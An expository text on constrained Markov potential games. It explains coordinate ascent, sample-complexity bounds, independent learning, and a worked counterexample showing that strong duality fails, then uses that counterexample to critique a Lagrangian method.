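Best responses cannot cycle in a potential game, because any player's improvement raises the common potential function Φ by the same amount. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) adds constraints that all players share. A feasible profile that maximizes Φ is still an equilibrium, but finding one is a non-convex problem.

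Coordinate ascent looks for any equilibrium. The players start from a feasible profile. In each round, every player computes a feasible response whose payoff is within ε/2 of the best it can get while the others' strategies stay fixed. Only the player with the largest gain changes its strategy. The process stops when no computed gain exceeds ε/2, so no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

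With n players, H stages and rewards between 0 and 1, Φ can vary by at most nH. Each change raises Φ by more than ε/2, so there are at most 2nH/ε changes. For two players, six stages and ε = 0.1, this bound is 240. For discounted payoffs normalised to lie between 0 and 1, the bound is 2n/ε, and each response is the solution of a linear program over occupation measures.

The limits must be shared so that a player who respects them also keeps the others feasible. Finding a feasible starting point can be difficult. With a single limit, the players can find one by minimising the constrained cost as if one decision-maker chose everyone's actions. That problem has an optimal strategy without randomisation, which the players can carry out independently.

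If the players do not know the transition probabilities, they must estimate them from samples. When they can sample any state and action, and there is one limit with slack ζ, Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples, up to logarithmic factors, by a multiple of H^8/(ε³ζ²). If the players can learn only by playing, and must never exceed the limit while they learn, the bound becomes a multiple of H^10/(ε^5 c²), where c ≤ ζ is the slack of safe strategies they already know. Both bounds grow with the sum of the players' numbers of actions, not their product.

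Coordinate ascent requires the players to take turns. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) removes this requirement for games with one shared cost. It adds a quadratic penalty for moving away from the current strategies to both the potential and the constrained cost. This makes each step a convex problem, which the players solve approximately with gradient steps that reduce the objective or, when needed to satisfy the constraint, the cost. The penalty is a sum of one term per player, so each player can update its own strategy at the same time as the others. Under technical conditions on the constraint, the number of samples needed for an approximate equilibrium is polynomial in the size of the problem.

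### Why multipliers fail

With a single decision-maker, one can replace a limit on the cost c with a penalty of λ per unit of c and then look for the right λ. The same idea turns a constrained potential game into an unconstrained one with rewards r_i − λc, for which fast methods exist. But it relies on strong duality, which holds when the best feasible value equals the minimum over λ of the penalized problem's maximum. Alatur and colleagues prove that strong duality can fail with several players.

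Their counterexample, worked out in the 2023 preprint of the paper, has one state and two players who share the same reward. They get 3 if both choose their first action, 4 if both choose their second, and 2 otherwise. The probability that both choose the second action must not exceed ½. If they choose it independently with probabilities p and q, their reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq, subject to pq ≤ ½.

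The best feasible choice is p = q = 1/√2, with a reward of about 3.09. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the maximum of 3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(½ − pq) is the larger of 3 + λ/2 and 4 − λ/2. This maximum is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5. A shared coin toss between "both first" and "both second" would earn exactly 3.5 and meet the limit, but independent players cannot produce it. The duality gap, about 0.41, is the reward they lose because they cannot coordinate.

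At λ = 1, "both first" and "both second" are equally good solutions of the charged problem, but "both second" exceeds the limit. Coordinate ascent always stays in the feasible set, but it may not find the best equilibrium. If it starts at "both first", it stops there with a reward of 3, because neither player gains by changing alone.

Even when strong duality holds, the charged problem can have solutions that are not equilibria. If the reward for choosing different actions rises from 2 to 3, the reward becomes 3 + pq, and both values equal 3.5. At λ = 1, the charge cancels the gain from pq, so every profile solves the charged problem. One such profile is p = q = ½, which is not an equilibrium because either player could raise the reward by choosing its second action with certainty.

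### The Lagrangian method of 2025

Feng and colleagues also use multipliers and state that strong duality holds for a shared limit under the Slater condition. The counterexample contradicts this. It satisfies the Slater condition with a margin of ½, because either player can bring the constrained cost to zero by choosing its first action, but it has a duality gap. The statement is true if the players may use a common lottery over profiles, because the reward and the cost are then linear in the lottery's probabilities.

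Their algorithm produces such a lottery. In each of T rounds, a subroutine finds an ε-equilibrium of the unconstrained potential game with rewards r_i − λc. The algorithm then raises λ if the profile's cost exceeds the limit and lowers λ if the cost is below it. At the end, it draws one of the T profiles at random, possibly with more weight on later rounds. The result isn't a stationary profile, because the players must all use the same draw and remember it for the rest of the game. Replacing the draw with independent stationary strategies generally changes the costs.

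According to the theorem of Feng and colleagues, both the expected gain from a feasible deviation and the expected amount by which the drawn profile exceeds the limit are of order ε + 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the excess cannot hold in general. In the counterexample, "both second" is an equilibrium of the charged game as long as λ ≤ 2. If the subroutine returns it whenever possible, λ climbs to 2 and stays close to it. About half the rounds then give "both second" and half give "both first". The average cost approaches the limit of ½, but half the draws exceed the limit by ½, so the expected excess stays near ¼ however large T is.

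The same work gives a test of the Slater condition for a single shared limit. For each player i, the test treats all the others as one opponent who tries to maximise the constrained cost while player i tries to minimise it. This is an unconstrained two-player zero-sum game, which is easier to solve. If its value is below the limit for every i, each player has a strategy that keeps the cost below the limit whatever the others do, so the Slater condition holds. If the value is at or above the limit for some player, the condition may still hold when there are three or more players, because the combined opponent can coordinate its actions in ways that independent players cannot.
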